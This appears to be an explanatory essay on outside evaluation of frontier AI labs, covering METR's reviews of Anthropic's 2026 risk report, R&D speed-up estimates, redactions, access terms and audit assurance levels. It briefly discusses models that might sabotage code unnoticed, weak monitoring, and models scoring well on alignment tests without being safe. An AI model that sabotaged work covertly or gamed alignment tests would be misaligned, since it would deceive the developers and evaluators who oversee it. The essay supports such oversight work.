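A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment poses in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends that rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

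Claims about a model's safety offer different kinds of reassurance. Suppose a model writes much of a company's code. The company may be safe because the model lacks the skill to sabotage the code unnoticed, because it has no tendency to try, or because monitoring would catch an attempt. If safety depends mainly on the model's lack of skill, a more capable successor could remove that protection.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR gave their best guess that the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples included only in Anthropic's internal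 version of the report also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Their criticism is stronger evidence than their agreement, because assessors can find a gap in an argument by reading it, but to confirm that the risk was low they would also need any evidence the company had left out of its report or never collected.

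### How fast was Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

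They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but were very unsure.

The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
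|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public data are therefore better evidence for a speedup in progress than for any exact figure.

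Anthropic's public August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

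METR's estimate of about two can't show that the August statement was wrong, because it includes later data. The 1.97 figure is better evidence because it comes from what Anthropic already knew. A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, but many readers of Anthropic's sentence would have imagined something like 1.5. Only someone who had seen both versions could notice the difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

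Outside review had already led Anthropic to revise an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR then published a second review that considered planned changes and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match.

### What the public could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a serious weakness. According to its opening note, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help competing developers move faster.

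METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which is rare when a developer edits its own report.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) takes the redactions to imply that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but the redacted evidence may not settle the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

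For this evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's data. That is better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR does not sell AI models. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the team was probably not just confirming what it already believed.

### Who gets access, and on what terms?

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives evaluators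 other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and let the teams use their own methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they produce an answer.

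| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's new access at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One section of an internal report | Risk assessments using internal tools and information | Agreed with each assessor |
| Payment | METR relies on donations | None for the November assessment, apart from free use of AI models | METR relies on donations; the other assessors' terms may differ |
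| Right to publish | Subject to Anthropic's veto | Yes, with no veto | Yes |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any part, but redacted nothing | Announced as narrow; in the November assessment, any non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | METR published a week after its November assessment ended | OpenAI can request one |

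METR is better off without the veto, because a company with a veto can block an unwelcome report. The new redaction terms are harder to judge. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, when it had broader power to redact, but it redacted most of the best evidence from the November assessment. The November assessment covered far more sensitive information, so the redactions don't show that Anthropic had become less open. Even without a veto, though, a company can still decide how much of the evidence outsiders see.

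Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where government examiners work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

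Gyges is right that METR has no authority to order changes, and it can't stop a release. But it can make Anthropic's statements harder to believe, which matters to a company about to sell shares. The critical reviews of October and November weaken the objection about independence. Friendly assessors might still publish some criticism and soften the rest, though, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

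### How thorough was the assessment?

"Independently assessed" can describe a week of tests or months of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. Brundage is a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an organisation that promotes such audits.

At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as in today's outside tests, and have to trust much of what the company tells them. At Level 2, they see more non-public information and look at the organisation as well as its models, so they can compare more of its statements with internal evidence. Level 3 requires deeper checking and less trust in the company. At Level 4, the checking is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, so governments could rely on the results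 in an international treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The top levels require methods that do not yet exist.

Two of METR's assessments show what greater access adds. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, with a small amount of extra information from the company. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to judge this more confidently. This assessment was close to Level 1. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic was closer to Level 2, because METR could compare public statements with internal data, but it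 was far from Level 4 because Anthropic had supplied those data.

The paper also calls for audits of the whole organisation. METR has tried this with several developers at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and shared information about how it used and monitored them. METR plans to repeat such reports at intervals, whether or not a company is releasing a model. This timing matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it.

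An assurance level describes how thorough an audit was, so auditors could complete a Level 4 audit and find the developer's models dangerous. If these levels become widely used, some developers will probably advertise the level without the findings, as software companies have done with SOC 2 reports. Requiring anyone who quotes a level to link to the findings would help.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditing should come first. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. An audit needs a claim precise enough to check, and Cotra finds developers' claims about losing control of AI too vague. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' work as well as the developers'.

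The two approaches seem useful for different kinds of statements. An auditor can check whether a company monitors all its training runs. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a major part of training, when their three-week test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. No agreed procedure could show that "the risk is low" is true, so an investigation like Cotra's is more useful for that statement than an audit.

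### Which safeguards from certification would work now?

Several safeguards from product certification, such as stating an assessment's scope, do not require agreement on what a safe model is. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their review by explaining that they had read one internal report, so readers can see that the review is not a full investigation. Every assessment could also list the models it covered, the dates, the evidence the company refused to share, and the company's rights over the text.

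METR currently has the right to publish, but a less determined assessor with the same right could stay silent about a bad result, much as some New York employers did with their hiring audits. Developers could just as easily accept a contract that requires the assessor to publish its conclusions and a list of redactions within, say, 60 days. The contract could allow a longer delay for an unfixed security flaw.

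An industry fund or a government, rather than the developer, could also assign and pay assessors, much as the researchers did in the Gujarat trial. METR's reliance on donations already removes one source of pressure, but the developer still decides which assessors get access. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay and to alternatives.

Re-checking a developer's results would only partly work. A second team could rerun a sample of tests or repeat the analysis of the developer's data, and would quickly catch invented results. But METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 by analysing one index in different ways, so two careful, honest teams could still disagree widely.

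| Safeguard | Usable now? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Yes | What the assessors did and did not examine |
| Duty to publish | Yes | Whether bad results stay hidden |
| Independent selection | Yes, if there are enough assessors | That the developer did not pick a friendly one |
| Re-checks | For test results and records | Whether the reported figures are genuine |
| Bonus for accurate assessors | Only where a true value is known | Which assessors measure well |
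| Pass mark or safety certificate | No | Whether the model is safe enough |

A bonus for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and nobody has one for the risk from misalignment. A safety certificate requires both that answer and a pass mark. Without them, a certifier would be certifying its own opinion, as the sellers of private AI Act certificates do. For the same reason, lawmakers can't yet sensibly give developers the kind of legal presumption that comes with following a cited standard.

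The missing measures may not arrive soon. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that models now get nearly everything right on many older tests, so those tests can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests by August, according to ai.rud.is. Cotra adds that it is hard to know whether good scores on alignment tests reflect safe behaviour or training to do well on those tests.

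### Secrecy, security, cost and expertise

Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy, mainly about research methods and computing power. If Anthropic published exactly how AI speeds up its research, competitors could copy the method, and progress might become even faster and harder to control. The case is weaker for evidence about how well a safeguard works, because competitors that copied a good safeguard would make everyone safer. Cotra points out that researchers already learn how other companies handle alignment training and monitoring from those companies' public reports, which often lack the detail the researchers need.

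A government could read full reports that would be dangerous to publish. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A regulator with a permanent right to see such reports could review them for every developer, and more calmly than Congress could, though it would need experts to interpret them.

Outside assessors also give hackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from the spring. In March, attackers stole a key for accessing public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

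Good working practices can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Assessors who work in the developer's offices and on its equipment also have less need to take data away. But this gives the developer more control over what they see, so they should keep their own record of what they asked for and did not get.

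Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. The assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, plus some Anthropic staff time. Donors also seem willing to pay, since METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Smaller developers could reasonably have lighter assessments if their models are less capable.

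The shortage of experts is a harder problem. An assessor has to understand how frontier models work and how a test can mislead, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers or know people who do. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so random assignment would often have few assessors to choose from. METR's mistakes could also affect judgements about several companies at once.

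Ordinary auditors can do some of the work, such as checking whether a company followed its own release procedure, kept its records or ran the tests it promised. That would leave specialists more time to judge what the results mean. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests also let newcomers gain experience and show that they are competent without waiting for a developer to invite them in.
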